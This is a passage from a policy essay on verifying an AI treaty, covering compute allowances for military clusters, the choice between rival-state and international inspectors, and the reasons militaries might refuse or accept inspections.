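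A safe allowance depends on the treaty's training limit. The table shows the largest single cluster that would need at least a year to reach each limit, and how small that cluster would have to be after three years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

| Training limit | Allowance at the start (H100e) | Allowance after three years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 300 |
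| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 3,000 |

At the lowest limit, the allowance would be less than half the capacity of the Naval Postgraduate School's one new rack, so no defence ministry would find it useful. At 10²⁷ FLOP, it would be nearly twice the capacity of El Capitan, which might be enough to win over a weapons laboratory. But the laboratory would have to give up most of its chips within three years unless the treaty also slowed research. A military that depended on its allowance would probably resist every reduction.

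Inspectors would still have to count the chips held under the allowance. Otherwise a state could add smuggled chips to an exempt site, where nobody would look for them. Allies could also pool their allowances, so negotiators of a treaty with ten friendly members would have to consider their combined capacity.

### Whose inspectors?

A state may object more to who inspects it than to being inspected at all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with many members, an international organisation did the inspecting in 47 percent of cases. These figures reflect what negotiators chose and don't measure how well each type of inspector found violations.

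Inspectors from a rival state have an obvious reason to be thorough. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years to monitor its gate. But rivals also have the strongest reason to spy. A neutral body could in principle remove this trade-off between thoroughness and secrecy by seeing everything and reporting only whether the host had complied.

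Both sides would have to trust that body to report a violation and to keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman cite the CIA's penetration of the UN teams in Iraq as a reason for doubt. Staffing could be another weakness. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who understood a military cluster would be an attractive recruit for a company or an intelligence service.

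International organisations have more experience of remote monitoring, which they use eight to nine times as often as rival states do. For a treaty mainly between the United States and China, using both international and rival-state staff seems more promising than relying on either alone. Neutral staff could run the cameras and handle the raw data, while inspectors from the rival state check the equipment and choose which racks to count.

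### Why they might refuse

A defence ministry clearly benefits from keeping its chips secret, but it can't be sure that a treaty would protect it. Its computers may hold nuclear weapons designs and the names of spies. Inspectors could learn secrets that no later government can take back, while a rival can stop admitting inspectors whenever it likes, as Russia did.

A state that expects to win has a further reason to refuse. Daley accepts that if a lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would gain little from letting a rival see how far ahead it was. The United States leads in computing capacity, so officials in Washington could easily reason this way. China might refuse, as Britain once did, because a full count would show how little it had.

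Official statements in 2026 give little sign that militaries would let inspectors in. Washington and Beijing have discussed incident channels, model testing and human control of military decisions, none of which requires anyone to enter a military data centre. Their dispute over South Korea's submarines better suggests how they might argue about inspections. On 18 November, China's ambassador to the IAEA, Li Song, said that the agency's board and all member states should decide how it monitors the submarines' fuel. The US State Department replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate safeguards with a government, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

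China was asking for a say in an American ally's military programme, and the United States was resisting. Either government might argue the opposite if inspectors wanted to enter one of its own bases.

### Why they might accept

Governments have overruled their armed forces on inspections before. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar.

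The two sides then limited inspectors to watching one production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. Coe and Vaynman credit these changes with making the 1987 treaty possible, even though both sides knew that some violations could go undetected.

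Fear of the other side's chips could also make a military more willing to admit inspectors. A general might object to Chinese inspectors but object even more to knowing nothing about a Chinese military cluster. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is most plausible if both governments expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small lead to last, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A military could then keep training models as long as it declared the large runs and let the other side monitor them.

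That bargain requires much less of a military than a ban does, so generals seem more likely to accept it. Each government would know sooner if its rival was training a dangerous model but, unlike a ban, the treaty would not oblige the rival to stop.
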